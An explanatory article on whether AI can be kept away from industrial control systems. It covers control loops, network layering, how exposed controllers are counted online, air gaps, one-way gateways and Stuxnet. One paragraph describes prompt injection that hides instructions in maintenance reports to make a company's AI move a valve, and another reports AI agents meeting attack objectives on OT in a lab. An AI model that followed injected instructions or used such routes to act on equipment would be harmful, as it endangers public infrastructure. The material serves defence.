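# Can AI Be Kept Away from Physical Infrastructure That Is Already Online?

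## What would it mean to keep AI away from physical systems?

One common proposal for limiting the harm that artificial intelligence (AI) could do is to keep it away from physical infrastructure such as power grids, water plants, factories, and weapons. This usually means that nobody should connect an AI model to the equipment, and that no decision a model makes should take effect until a person has approved it. This would be easy for an isolated machine. But infrastructure already runs on computers, many of those computers exchange data with offices and suppliers, and some operators already use AI to help run the infrastructure. Keeping AI away therefore requires someone to know every path by which a command can reach a pump or a breaker, and to decide what to do about each one.

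Engineers call the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment operational technology (OT). The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers building heating, rail control and the badge readers that unlock doors as well as heavy industry, and it places OT in all sixteen sectors that the US government treats as critical infrastructure. The main difference from office computing is that OT acts directly on the physical world, so a restart, which is usually enough after an office server crashes, may not undo the harm. If a chemical plant opens the wrong valve, for example, it may be unable to recover the chemicals released.

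### How a command reaches a valve

A hypothetical water tank supplies a town and fills through an inlet valve. Its normal level is 60%, and damage begins at 95%. After accounting for outflow, the level can rise by at most 0.5 percentage points a second. The inlet valve takes 8 seconds to shut, and the level sensor can be off by 1 percentage point. These numbers are illustrative. A tank at its normal level would take at least 70 seconds to reach the damage level, because it would have to rise 35 points at no more than 0.5 points a second.

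A control loop regulates the tank's level. The sensor measures the level and sends the reading to a controller, which compares it with the set point (the target value, here 60%) and works out a command. The command goes to an actuator, a device that turns a command into a physical change. Here the actuator is the motor on the inlet valve. The valve moves, the level changes, and the sensor measures again. According to NIST, cycle times for such loops range from milliseconds to minutes.

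The tank's controller is a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that reads sensors, runs fixed logic and commands equipment many times a second. This is closed-loop control, because the result of each command feeds back into the next. The output changes equipment directly, with no person between decision and action, which is what matters for the argument about AI. Such control has been used since decades before the current worry, partly because people can't react quickly or regularly enough to replace it. A rule against all automatic control would therefore forbid the PLC along with the AI. The narrower worry is that a model whose next output nobody can fully predict would replace or steer fixed logic that an engineer can read line by line.

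An operator watches the tank's level on a screen and can change the set point. Supervisory software collects readings from many controllers and sends set points to them. When the equipment is spread over a region, as with pipelines or a power grid, this software is usually called SCADA, for supervisory control and data acquisition. One program can also calculate the set point that another program maintains. For example, a program might use a forecast of tomorrow's demand to set the tank's target level tonight.

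Engineers keep track of these layers with the Purdue model, which researchers at Purdue University developed in the early 1990s. The version below follows Santander Pelaez (2023) in *Controlling network access to ICS systems* (ICS stands for industrial control systems) and adds the tank.

| Level | What sits there | At the water company |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Corporate network: email, billing, backups | Head office |
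| 4 | Business network at one site | The site manager's PC |
| 3 | Site-wide supervision: engineering workstations, databases of past readings | The workstation from which an engineer reprograms the PLC |
| 2 | Local supervision: operator screens for one process | The screen that shows the tank's level and set point |
| 1 | Controllers | The PLC |
| 0 | Field devices | The level sensor and the valve motor |

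Ordinary information technology occupies Levels 4 and 5, OT occupies Levels 0 to 3, and the internet is above Level 5. Suppose the site manager wants a fuller tank before a hot weekend. NIST recommends firewall rules that stop Level 4 devices from communicating directly with Levels 2, 1 or 0, so on a well-built network the manager's PC cannot contact the PLC directly. The request goes first to a buffer zone between Levels 4 and 3, where intermediary machines relay permitted traffic and block the rest. Software at Level 3 passes the new set point to Level 2, Level 2 passes it to the PLC, and the PLC opens the valve. The company can check the command at each hop, though an intruder could also change it there.

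In *The Purdue Model*, an introduction from the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, Mathezer points out that devices at the lower levels have more access to the process and fewer security features of their own, so they depend on the layers above them. OT also often lasts ten to fifteen years, compared with three to five for office equipment, and many older systems have no encryption or password protection. A PLC without these protections will accept a set point from any machine that can reach it.

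The Purdue model was never meant as a security standard, and some people doubt it still describes real plants. Mathezer recounts a 2019 conference debate in which Brad Hegrat argued that the model was dead because office and industrial networks had merged. Joel Langill conceded that the network architecture was probably dead but defended the model as a way to picture how the parts of a system fit together. The model is still useful for asking where an AI system sits and what lies between it and physical equipment such as a valve.

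Protecting the tank means protecting the set point, the PLC's program and the sensor readings as well as the valve. Raising the set point to 97% would make the PLC overfill the tank while working exactly as designed. Rewriting the PLC's program would mean the set point on the screen no longer matters. A PLC that receives a false, steady reading of 40% keeps filling the tank, whatever the true level. NIST lists unauthorised commands, altered software and false information sent to operators among the incidents that an OT system may face.

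### Three routes from an AI model to the tank

In the most visible route, the operator connects the model on purpose. The water company might let an AI system choose the set point every hour, so that the pumps run when electricity is cheap. No attack is involved, and the traffic passes every firewall because the company configured them to allow it. The danger is that the model makes a mistake or encounters conditions unlike those in its training data.

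A second possibility is that someone uses AI to break in. The intruder would probably use an AI agent, a model that chooses and carries out actions through software tools with little step-by-step human direction. This can happen even if the water company has never bought any AI, because the intruder can use paths that the company built for people, such as a supplier's remote login. In *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, Townsend (2026) reported that AI models met every objective in eight scenarios in an isolated laboratory at the consultancy Booz Allen. *PLCBench* (2026) tests whether an agent that can already reach a PLC can cause sustained physical harm.

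*Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* (Crichton, Ji and colleagues, 2024), a workshop report from Georgetown University, divides AI risk to infrastructure in much the same way, into failures or weaknesses in the AI that operators deploy and malicious use of AI against them. A rule that forbids water companies to install AI addresses only the first risk, because it doesn't stop an intruder from using AI.

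A model can also affect the plant without a data connection to it, by acting through people or other systems. An operator might ask a chatbot what an alarm means, get a confident wrong answer and raise the set point by hand. An engineer might load PLC code written by a model without reading it closely. A firewall can't inspect model output that a person carries to the controls by hand. A model could also disrupt something the tank depends on, such as its electricity supply, without ever interacting with the water company.

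Real cases can combine the routes. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI model reads, so that the model follows those instructions instead of its user's. If the water company's own AI system reads maintenance reports and also controls the set point, an outsider who can insert instructions into a report may be able to move the valve through a connection that the company approved.

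### Connection, authority and effect

A guardrail is any technical, procedural or legal measure meant to stop an AI system from causing a given harm. Guardrails around equipment can block an AI system's connection, deny it the authority to act, or limit what any action can do.

Most people who talk about keeping AI away from physical systems mean denying the connection. The complete version is an air gap, the absence of any network connection between a system and the outside world. Segmentation is milder. It divides a network into zones and allows only listed traffic between them, as in the manager's request above. A one-way gateway falls between the two. It is hardware that lets data leave a protected network but physically cannot carry data in. With a one-way gateway between the tank's control network and the office, an AI model in the office could analyze every reading but would have no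 electronic way to send a command back. The drawback is that the company's own staff couldn't adjust the tank from the office either.

Denying authority leaves the AI connected but stops it from acting alone. Usually, a person must approve each proposed action before it takes effect. If the model recommends a level of 75%, for example, nothing happens until the operator agrees. This keeps most of the benefit of the model's advice, but it assumes that the software enforces the rule and that the operator has time to think and knows enough to say no. An intruder can also bypass the approval step by sending commands straight to the PLC.

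Limits on effect apply whoever gives the order, so nobody needs to work out whether a command came from an operator, an intruder or a model. The company could program the PLC to reject any set point above 80%. It could add a safety system, which is separate equipment that forces a process into a safe state when it crosses a limit, whatever the main controller commands. It could also fit an overflow pipe, which works without a computer. But these measures cover only the harms that an engineer thought of. A high-level cutoff would not protect against a set point of 5%, which would leave the town short of water. Some safety systems are also not fully separate. NIST describes modern designs that exchange data with the main controller, whereas older ones were physically and logically separate from it.

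An operator can use all of these together. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies, recommends roughly that. Governments can require them by law. AI companies can also withhold their models from people who would use them to break in.

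### The "just don't connect it" argument

If AI could be kept completely disconnected from physical systems, the other guardrails would matter much less. The case for relying on disconnection begins with the everyday argument that computers have no arms or legs and anyone can turn them off. *Stuxnet, not Skynet*, a forum essay from April 2023, reports this argument and rejects it, arguing that drones, robots and cyberweapons would be enough for AI to do the damage, and that people would give AI control of them for profit or military advantage. (Stuxnet was malware that fed false readings to technicians at Iran's Natanz nuclear site.)

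One commenter replied that this was a concession, because if the danger depends on robot factories and drones, then "human control of dangerous end-effectors" (the parts of machines that do physical work) would stop it. The commenter acknowledged that such control might fail if an AI system were so persuasive that its human controllers gave way, or if people could not identify the dangerous equipment in advance. But the commenter argued that neither follows merely from the existence of a very intelligent program.

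Set out in full, the argument needs four premises:

1. To cause physical harm, an AI system needs a channel to equipment.
2. People can find those channels and close them.
3. The channels stay closed.
4. Without those channels, an AI system cannot cause comparable harm in some other way.

If all four premises hold, it doesn't matter how capable the model is or what it was trained to want. This is attractive because nobody has to trust or understand the model. The answers below test these premises.

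The argument depends on what "channel" means. If it means any way a model's output can end up moving equipment, the first premise is close to a truism, but the second is hopeless, because a conversation with an operator would count as a channel and nobody can find and close all of those. If it means a path for data into the control system, closing the channels is at least a job an engineer could be given, but the argument then needs the fourth premise to rule out all the other ways a model's output could move equipment. Sliding between the two meanings is easy and makes the argument look stronger than it is. The narrower meaning is more useful because it separates what a network engineer can fix from what remains afterwards.

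Even on that meaning, the second premise depends on an accurate map, because the water company can't close a link it doesn't know about. *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and its international partners, warns that the edges of an OT network can be hard to identify, and gives the example of an unsecured radio link that may not appear on any diagram.

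The third premise is about habits and money more than cables. The NCSC guidance lists real-time analytics, predictive maintenance and remote administration among the benefits of connectivity, and a company that cuts a link will still want them. A contractor who would otherwise drive two hours to the tank has a good reason to want the remote login back. Somebody has to keep refusing such requests for the ten or fifteen years that a PLC may stay in service.

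The argument can also fail in part. If the company closes nine of the ten paths to its PLC, an intruder has to find the tenth and may lack the skill or time to do so. An intruder who found it could still reach the PLC. The overflow pipe protects the tank from overfilling in either case, if it is wide enough for the fastest inflow.

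## How connected are physical systems already?

Outsiders may be able to detect some of the paths to the water company's PLC. Anyone with the right software can test whether a controller responds to messages from the public internet, and several organisations run this test worldwide. The test can't show whether a plant's control network is linked to head office, a supplier or a cloud service, so the published counts measure direct exposure and reveal little about these other links.

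### How a scan finds a controller

A device on the public internet has a numerical address, and each address has 65,536 numbered ports through which different programs communicate. Industrial devices use their own protocols, or agreed message formats, and each protocol has a usual port. Modbus, the most widespread, normally uses port 502. Companies such as Censys and Shodan send short messages to many ports at many addresses, store the replies, and sell access to the records.

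An open port 502 is weak evidence of an industrial control system, because any program can use that port. In *All that Glitters is not Gold*, Mladenov, Erdődi and Smaragdakis (2025) counted only addresses that gave a valid reply to an opening message in an industrial protocol. A search by open port alone would have returned about 23 times as many addresses, and the extra ones were not industrial control systems. A valid reply may also contain the device's maker, model and software version, and an intruder can look up that version in public lists of known flaws.

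Some devices give a valid reply without identifying themselves, so searching by product name can greatly reduce the count. *427 or 4 Devices?* (Cheek, 2026) reports that an August 2026 search for British devices that answered Modbus messages on port 502 returned 427 results. A search on another platform for named products from one large maker, Schneider Electric, on the same port found four. Both searches were reasonable, but someone who saw only the second result would think Britain had little to worry about.

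### How many devices answer

Censys' *2026 State of the Internet* (2026) gives the newest worldwide count, an average of about 134,000 exposed hosts (internet addresses with industrial control software behind them) in early 2026. *2026 Global State of ICS/OT Exposure* (Umbelino, 2026), from the security company Bitsight, reports around 180,000 addresses a month during 2025, using 15 protocols. *Analysis of Publicly Accessible Operational Technology and Associated Risks* (Rodda and Mavroudis, 2025) reports 68,243 devices in Shodan's records, using a different set of 15 protocols. Differences in scanners, protocols and time windows explain at least part of the gap between 68,000 and 180,000. The total is best given as on the order of a hundred thousand.

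The United States has over 40,000 of the hosts in the Censys count, or 32%, roughly as many as all of Europe. Turkey is second with fewer than 10,000. Europe's share fell from 36.5% in 2024 to 32% in early 2026, while Asia's rose from 22% to 25%, according to an earlier preview of the report (Censys, 2026). Large industrial countries tend to have more hosts, so Umbelino also divided each country's count by its industrial energy use. On that coarse measure, the United States falls towards the bottom and Lithuania has by far the highest exposure.

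The pattern also depends on whose equipment a country buys. Censys' *CISA Alert* (2026) found that 71% of exposed controllers and related devices made by Rockwell Automation, an American company, were in the United States. Greece, Spain, Italy and Austria together had 86% of the exposed S7-1200s, a popular Siemens controller.

Sector is harder to determine, because a scan identifies a protocol and not the owner's business. But some protocols are used mainly by one kind of equipment, so they give a rough idea of the sector. The table shows the April 2024 results from Mladenov and colleagues for eight of their 17 protocols. A host that uses two of these protocols appears in both rows.

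| Protocol | Typical use | Apparently real hosts | Suspected decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modbus | Every sector | 49,040 | 4,511 |
| Niagara Fox | Building controls | 20,646 | 3,140 |
| EtherNet/IP | Factories, water, energy | 12,455 | 1,145 |
| BACnet | Building heating, lighting, access | 11,449 | 1,638 |
| S7 | Siemens controllers | 8,792 | 920 |
| IEC 104 | Electricity grids | 7,673 | 2,007 |
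| Tank gauging | Fuel storage | 5,409 | 2,156 |
| DNP3 | Electricity and water | 585 | 535 |

Building controls take up two of the four largest rows. Cheek found that they were even more prominent in Britain, where 273 of 564 exposed hosts were building automation systems, 110 were cellular routers (boxes that connect other equipment through the mobile phone network) and only 26 were controllers. Nearly half the systems therefore regulate things like heating and lighting, but most readers of a headline about 564 exposed industrial systems would picture power stations, even though the headline would be accurate.

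Searches for industrial devices online occasionally find national infrastructure. A narrow search in Comparitech's *Critical Infrastructure at Risk* found 179 suspected industrial devices, including one in a national railway network and two in national power grids.

### Why the counts are wrong

Decoys are the best-studied source of error. Security researchers set up fake controllers, called honeypots, to attract intruders and watch what they do. Mladenov and colleagues looked for default serial numbers from known decoy software, addresses in commercial data centres (where a real pump controller has no reason to be) and hosts with implausibly many open ports. They suspected that 15% of hosts were decoys in April 2024 and 25% in January 2025. The share varies widely by protocol, reaching 92% for one rare protocol, so subtracting a quarter from every count would not correct the error.

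A site with several devices may have several addresses. In *After the Minnesota Water System Cyberattacks*, Cheek (2026) combined neighbouring addresses in a sample of 434 American hosts with Rockwell equipment and got 285 groups, each probably one installation. At that ratio, the 2,945 American hosts that Censys reported in July 2026 would be about 1,900 installations. This is a rough correction, because the sample wasn't random and the grouping rule can overcount or undercount installations.

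Other errors make the counts too low. Mobile links come and go, and a scan misses any device whose link is down. Cheek found 1,512 Rockwell hosts in the United States in one snapshot and 2,810 over a month. Changing addresses explain little of the difference, since only 28 of the 2,623 devices that Cheek could track by serial number and model appeared at more than one address. Some mobile operators also put customers' equipment behind shared or private addresses that no outside scanner can reach. Some of the oldest Rockwell controllers use a protocol that the usual searches don't cover. A separate search for it returned 41 hosts, 34 of them missing from the main data.

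Even two searches of the same database can produce very different counts. Forescout (2026), a security company, found 2,844 American Rockwell controllers in Shodan on August 3, 2026, by searching for the maker's identification text. Cheek searched for a product label over roughly the preceding month and found 1,610.

Direct exposure looks roughly flat overall, and it is falling for some products that makers and governments have repeatedly warned about. Censys counted 4% more hosts in early 2026 than in 2024, which looks like slow growth, but decoys can hide a decline. Mladenov and colleagues' total rose from about 140,000 to 150,000 between April 2024 and January 2025, but the share of suspected decoys rose from 15% to 25%, so the number of apparently real hosts fell from about 120,000 to 112,000. Forescout found that the number of Rockwell controllers on their usual port fell by 47% between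 March 2020 and June 2026. Censys' *ICS & Iran, Part 2* (2026) found smaller falls, of 2.8% to 30.9% in nine months, for four product lines that had interested Iranian hackers.

### Direct and indirect connections

If the water company's PLC is attached to a cellular modem that forwards messages from the internet to it, the PLC counts as directly exposed, even though the modem technically has the address. This setup is common. Of 4,131 Rockwell hosts that Cheek examined in Censys data, 1,503 showed the software of one of two modem brands. SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) covers more than 100 exposed water systems that attackers targeted that July. These systems usually had a PLC wired straight to a cellular modem.

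Reaching a PLC doesn't guarantee control of it, since the owner may have set a password or disabled remote changes. But basic Modbus has no way to check who sent a command.

In another arrangement, the operator's screen is on the internet but the PLC is not directly exposed. A stranger who opens the screen can raise the tank's set point as the operator would. Rodda and Mavroudis note that scanning services now take pictures of exposed screens and sort them with machine learning, so an intruder can search for control panels without looking through thousands of images.

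Industrial devices can also be reached through the business network, even if none of them accepts connections from the internet. An intruder breaks into an office computer, finds an engineering workstation with access to both the business and industrial networks, and sends commands to the PLC from there. A worldwide scan would miss this link because it would show only ordinary office systems.

The best-known figure for links between control and business networks is old. In a column from the early 2010s, Communications of the ACM quoted Sean McGurk, a former official at the US Department of Homeland Security, on hundreds of assessments of private companies. He said his teams had never found a control network separated from the business network. They found 11 direct connections on average and up to 250. The assessed companies may not be typical, and many have since installed firewalls and buffer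 zones.

A supplier's remote access adds a second company's computers to the path into a plant. If a pump maker's technician logs in from the maker's office, anyone who takes over the technician's laptop may get the same access. A scan from outside might show the login page but not which plants are behind it. Suppliers also tend to reuse the same setup. Umbelino points out that if an integrator (a firm that assembles and installs control systems) sets up identical controllers at twenty sites, an attack that works against one will probably work against the other nineteen.

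With a cloud service, the device usually opens the connection. Umbelino describes newer controllers that can send readings directly to cloud platforms. Such a controller needn't accept incoming connections, which hides it from scanners and is safer than leaving a port open. But if the service can send settings back over the same connection, whoever controls the cloud account can control the equipment. A company with no exposed devices in any of the counts above could still have its set points determined in a data centre on another continent.

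### Why operators connect them

Much of the exposed equipment is in places where nobody works. Censys lists substations, pump houses and remote well sites, where a mobile link may be the best or only connection. A small utility with a dozen such sites can send someone out whenever an alarm sounds, or it can fit a modem at each site. Around 70% of the hosts in the Censys count are on consumer and mobile networks, a proportion that has barely changed in two and a half years.

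Staffed plants need outside information too. The ACM column lists corrected control programs from engineering consultants, security updates, new process recipes from the laboratory and remote help from vendors. Its author, a controls engineer, argued that disconnecting the network only moves this traffic onto laptops and USB sticks. Plants also have to send data out, because head office wants readings for planning and billing. Contractors who maintain the controllers usually want remote access so they don't have to drive to the site.

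AI gives operators a newer reason to connect their systems. In Dragos' *Preparing Critical Infrastructure for the AI Revolution* (2026), Robert Lee, who runs the industrial security company, describes chief executives, boards and investors pressing operators to adopt AI, and early deployments that put it directly into operations. Lee sells security for these networks, so he has an interest in raising alarm. Still, if a device's AI features run on the vendor's servers, its readings have to leave the site, and if the AI adjusts anything, its commands have to come back. A water company that bought such a product and then cut the link would lose the features it had paid for.

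### Owners who do not know

Operators can reconsider a connection they chose, but some may not know they have one. In August 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA warned in *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) that AI-assisted attackers were looking for exposed Siemens programmable logic controllers (PLCs). The agencies were particularly concerned about owners whose service providers or integrators may have remote access to their PLCs, because such owners "may not realize that their systems are exposed and at risk". The advisory listed manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, food and agriculture, and commercial facilities as the most targeted sectors.

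CISA (2026) described how this happens in an alert to water companies a few weeks earlier. An operator, vendor or integrator installs a cellular modem, nobody records it, and routine scans of the company's known addresses miss it. CISA told even utilities with mature security programmes to check.

People who find exposed devices often can't contact the owners because they can't work out who they are. A mobile modem's address identifies the phone company, not the owner. Cheek could link only 11 of the 564 British hosts to a named organisation. Mladenov and colleagues did reach one of northern Europe's largest energy providers, which confirmed that a real device was online by accident, and action followed. They also wrote to four industrial plants in Germany, but after 90 days none had replied and the controllers were still online.

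WaterISAC's *Why Every Published Count of Exposed Rockwell PLCs Differs* (2026), from an organisation through which American water utilities share security information, sensibly recommends that each utility ask its vendors what they installed and test its own addresses, because no outside scan can establish whether it is exposed. The utility should repeat the tests because the links come and go.

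### Which systems are exposed

The systems most clearly open to strangers online are building controls, fuel tank gauges and small unstaffed sites on mobile networks, such as water towers and sewage pumping stations. Tens of thousands of these systems are already online, so a rule against connecting AI to infrastructure would come too late for all of them.

Most industrial controllers are probably not in this position. Britain must have many thousands of them, and Cheek found 26. Even if all 427 Modbus results were unidentified controllers, they would be a small fraction of Britain's total. Nobody has a good worldwide count, so any percentage would be a guess. But the claim that everything is online is false if it means anyone can send a message to any machine.

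Many of the remaining controllers are still connected indirectly, through an office network, a supplier or a cloud service, and an intruder would have to get past some barrier to reach them. How hard that is depends on the plant, and the scans don't measure it. Fully separate systems do seem to exist at the extremes. The ACM column calls isolation a myth but makes exceptions for a home thermostat and, with less certainty, the reactor controls in nuclear plants.

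The town's water tank could belong to any of these groups. If it stands unstaffed on a hill and a contractor installed its modem, the company should start by assuming that strangers can reach it online.

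## Can critical systems be cut off from the internet?

The water company could unplug the modem on its hilltop tank. The PLC would keep holding the level at 60%, because the whole control loop runs on site, and strangers could no longer reach it over the internet. But head office would also be unable to monitor the tank remotely, and someone would have to drive up the hill to change the set point. There are several options between a live modem and no connection, and they differ in what they stop and how much trouble they cause operators.

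A system with no direct internet connection can still be connected to other networks. A power company may link its substations with its own fibre, which carries no public traffic, but also have a few office computers connected to both that fibre and the internet. Those computers provide an indirect way in.

### What an air gap stops

Engineers create an air gap by removing every cable, modem and radio link that joins the control network to anything else, so a remote intruder's messages can't reach it. In the strictest form, which ITPro's *What is an air gap and why do security teams use them?* calls a total physical air gap, the network is also kept physically away from any internet-connected device.

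The plant still needs files from outside. Suppose the maker of the PLC fixes a flaw in its software. An engineer downloads the update on an office PC, copies it to a USB drive, takes it to the engineering workstation and installs it. Malware on the office PC can reach the workstation on the same drive. A careful company scans the drive on a standalone machine, checks the maker's digital signature (a cryptographic stamp that no longer matches if anyone alters the file) and tries the update on a spare controller. All this takes time, and the company has to pay someone to do it for every update.

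*The air gap myth and reality*, an article on the trade site Automation.com, mentions ransomware that posed as a Rockwell Automation update under the file name "Allenbradleyupdate.zip". An engineer who was fooled by it could have carried the file across the air gap into an isolated system. The article also warns about temporary remote access, which is usually legitimate. If a plant connects a modem for an afternoon so that a supplier can diagnose a fault, it has no air gap during that time. Contractors' laptops are a similar worry because they may have recently been connected to many other companies' networks.

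### Segmentation with a buffer zone

Most plants that need both protection and a steady exchange of data use segmentation, which divides a network into zones. A firewall between two zones compares each message with a list of permitted senders, recipients and ports, and drops anything that doesn't match. Some firewalls also inspect the command in each message, so they can let an office computer read a tank's level but not change its set point.

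A buffer zone adds a second firewall, so no connection runs all the way from the office to the plant. A database at Level 3 copies the tank's readings to another database in the buffer zone, and the office reads the copy. A supplier's technician logs in to a computer in the zone, called a jump host, and works on the plant from there. Software updates stay on a server in the zone until someone has checked them.

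Allowing only listed connections between network zones stops direct contact and can keep an intruder in one zone from spreading to the next, but it does not stop traffic that the list permits. If the jump host is allowed to contact the engineering workstation, an intruder who takes over the jump host can contact it too. The lists also tend to grow, because people add entries for new suppliers and urgent repairs but rarely delete old ones.

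A common objection to segmentation is that it may not work on old equipment. Humphrey's *Cyber Digital Twin-Informed Zero Trust Architecture* reports the first phase of a project at the US Defense Logistics Agency, which supplies the armed forces. The team limited controllers in the agency's building systems to the communication they needed, and found that this worked on old equipment without disrupting operations. An intruder in a non-critical zone, who could previously have reached the whole network, stayed contained. These findings come from a programme manager's own progress slides, and the agency still had to work out how to maintain the scheme across 1,500 devices in 59 buildings. Humphrey also recommends treating every exception for old equipment as a potential attack path.

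John Strand, owner of Black Hills Information Security, is less hopeful. He said that operators can't isolate some old systems from the rest of the network "without creating serious operational problems" (The IT Nerd, 2026, *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*). Both accounts could be right. A warehouse can probably tolerate an hour without heating controls while engineers find out which message they blocked by mistake, but a hospital or a water treatment works can tolerate much less of this trial and error.

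### One-way gateways

A firewall runs software, and intruders look for flaws in it as in any other software. *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?* (Hinton, 2026) describes a survey in which 24% of reported industrial incidents involved an exploited firewall or other device at the network's edge. A one-way gateway uses hardware that blocks inward traffic whatever the software does. A transmitter on the plant side sends data as pulses of light down an optical fibre. The office side has only a receiver, so even an intruder who controls every computer in the office can't send light back down the fibre.

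One-way gateways are difficult to use with ordinary network software, which relies on replies. In a normal file transfer, the recipient acknowledges each piece and the sender repeats any piece that goes missing. No acknowledgement can return through a one-way gateway, so the gateway has a small computer on each side. The plant-side computer acknowledges the data locally, numbers the pieces and sends them across, often with some duplicates in case of loss. The office-side computer reassembles the pieces and makes a copy available to the office. If a number is missing, the office-side computer can raise an alarm but can't request the missing piece.

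With such a gateway, neither suppliers nor head office could log in to repair or adjust the tank's equipment, and updates would still come in on USB drives. Some sites add a second gateway that carries updates inward. Malware can also travel inward through it, so it needs all the checks that an ordinary inward connection would need.

A one-way gateway also does not keep the plant's data secret. CISA and its partner agencies warn that operating data collected in one place could help an attacker plan more precise physical damage. An intruder on the office network might study a year of the tank's readings, then look for another way to send the plant a command.

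### Sending data to an AI system that can't reply

The same agencies recommend push-based designs for AI, in which the plant sends data out and the AI system has no standing access to the plant. In a pull-based design, the AI vendor's server logs in to the plant's database to retrieve data, so anyone who breaks into the vendor gets a working login to that database.

In a push-based design, the tank's database might send the level, the inflow and the pump's electrical current to a staging server in the buffer zone every minute. The staging server would log the data and forward it to an AI system in the office or the cloud. The AI system would help run the plant by showing predictions to a maintenance planner, without sending any messages to the plant itself. If it predicted that a pump bearing would fail within a month, for example, the planner would order a new one.

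"Push" describes only who starts the transfer. The other side can still reply over an ordinary network connection, and cloud-connected controllers already receive new settings this way. To close that route, the company needs either one-way hardware or plant software that ignores everything in the reply except confirmation that the data arrived. The agencies therefore recommend that whenever plant data has to reach the business network, it go one way through staging servers that keep an audit trail.

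The design works for AI that gives advice. But an AI system that chooses the tank's set point every hour has to send commands into the control network, so the company would have to open a path for them or put the model inside that network. The agencies suggest asking vendors whether their products can work on site without continuous internet access. Moving the model inside keeps outsiders from reaching it over the network, but the model then has direct control of the valve and can still make mistakes.

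| Arrangement | What it blocks | What still crosses |
|---|---|---|
| Air gap | All network traffic | USB drives, laptops, suppliers' files, temporary modems |
| Segmentation with a buffer zone | Unlisted traffic and direct connections from office to plant | Listed traffic, including an intruder's if it comes from a permitted machine |
| One-way gateway | All inward traffic on that path | Outgoing data; inward files on USB drives and laptops |
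| Push-based transfer over an ordinary link | Connections started from outside | Outgoing data; replies, if plant software acts on them |

### Is the air gap a myth?

The engineer Eric Byres made the best-known case against air gaps in *The Air Gap* (Byres, 2013), the Communications of the ACM column that supplied the figure of 11 connections per plant. Byres called air gaps an enduring myth and argued that the laptops and USB drives used to move data in place of a network connection are harder to manage and just as easy to infect. Byres also pointed out that control-system makers' security manuals no longer recommended air gaps. Siemens had advised customers to use one in 2011 but withdrew the advice a few months later.

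The manuals are weak evidence because a company that sells networked controllers has little reason to draw diagrams without a network. Byres had a commercial interest too, as chief technology officer of Tofino Security, which sold firewalls for industrial networks. The claim "just as easy to infect" is also doubtful when the intruder is far away. Someone with a scanner can try thousands of exposed controllers in a night, but getting a USB drive into one particular workstation takes an accomplice, a careless employee or luck.

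Byres later clarified in *SCADA Air Gaps* that he was criticising people who believe their control system is completely isolated, not the technologies that separate networks. This version of the criticism is much easier to defend. Automation World's *Unicorns & Air Gaps* (2013) summarises a talk in which Byres complained that manufacturers use the supposed gap to excuse flaws in their products and that managers use it to excuse weak policies. An operator can accept these criticisms and still disconnect a control system's modem.

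In a 2017 blog post to governments, Microsoft objected to separate networks mainly because of their cost. A separate network needs its own servers, routers and management tools, with enough capacity for the busiest day of the year. Technicians have to maintain it on site instead of from a central office. The isolated machines miss security updates. Staff may grow careless because they feel safe, or may use private email to get around the inconvenience.

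Microsoft sells cloud services, which isolated systems couldn't use. More importantly, many of these drawbacks apply to offices. Civil servants who move documents between two computers all day lose a lot of time, but a PLC doesn't send email or need to rent extra computing power at busy times. The missed updates and technicians' visits do matter to a plant. Microsoft also cites USBee and AirHopper, two techniques that use radio emissions to get data out of isolated computers. An intelligence agency should worry about those, but they wouldn't let an attacker send a command to a valve.

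Industry is moving towards more connection. *Industrial AI drives new approach to OT cyber security* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that, according to the research firm IoT Analytics, companies are moving away from isolated plants and adopting security designs that assume links between plants, cloud services and offices. *OT/ICS Report* (Sivesind, 2026) declares that the era of protection by air gaps and complexity is over, because attackers in 2025 were mapping the control loops of critical infrastructure. This mapping is a good reason to stop relying on complexity, but it isn't evidence against air gaps, since an attacker who understands a control loop still needs a way to reach it.

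### What nuclear plants do

Byres and Microsoft make an exception for nuclear plants. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2009 rule requires each plant to protect the computers that matter for safety, security and emergency response, but it doesn't require an air gap. Each plant describes its method in a plan that the commission approves. The commission's guidance describes one acceptable design with five levels of protection. Safety and security systems belong in the innermost level, and data may flow outward from the two innermost levels but not back in. Plants commonly enforce this with one-way gateways, and they check USB drives and laptops before anyone uses them near protected computers.

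Nuclear plants, the standard example of a sector that isolates itself, mostly rely on one-way transfer, which lets data out of the control system but lets no commands in. They can do without remote adjustment more easily than most facilities because they have trained staff on site day and night, often run at steady output for months, and change their control software rarely and after long review. A water company with a dozen unstaffed pumping stations has none of these advantages.

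In January 2003, before the rule existed, the Slammer worm was spreading across the internet at random and entered the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio through a contractor's forgotten connection that bypassed the company's firewall. Staff couldn't use a safety data display for nearly five hours. The reactor was already shut down, and the plant had a backup that the worm didn't affect.

### Stuxnet and the price of crossing

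Stuxnet is the usual example of an air gap failing. The malware reached control systems that had no internet connection at Natanz, Iran's uranium enrichment plant. Someone carried it in on a device, but sources differ on what kind. Microsoft cites Stuxnet as a case of USB drives bringing malware into physically separate hardware, while the Automation.com article attributes the infection to official devices that had been on the company network.

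Stuxnet damaged centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, while the technicians saw normal readings. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, estimated in December 2010 that it might have destroyed about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at the plant. Iran replaced them and kept enriching uranium.

Nobody has published a reliable figure for what this cost the attackers. Symantec, a security company that analysed the malware, estimated that five to ten core developers had needed about six months, not counting testers and managers. The attackers also needed detailed knowledge of the plant and matching equipment to practise on. Most researchers attribute the operation to the United States and Israel, though neither has officially acknowledged it. The malware then spread far beyond its target. By September 2010, when the operation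 was no longer secret, Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers.

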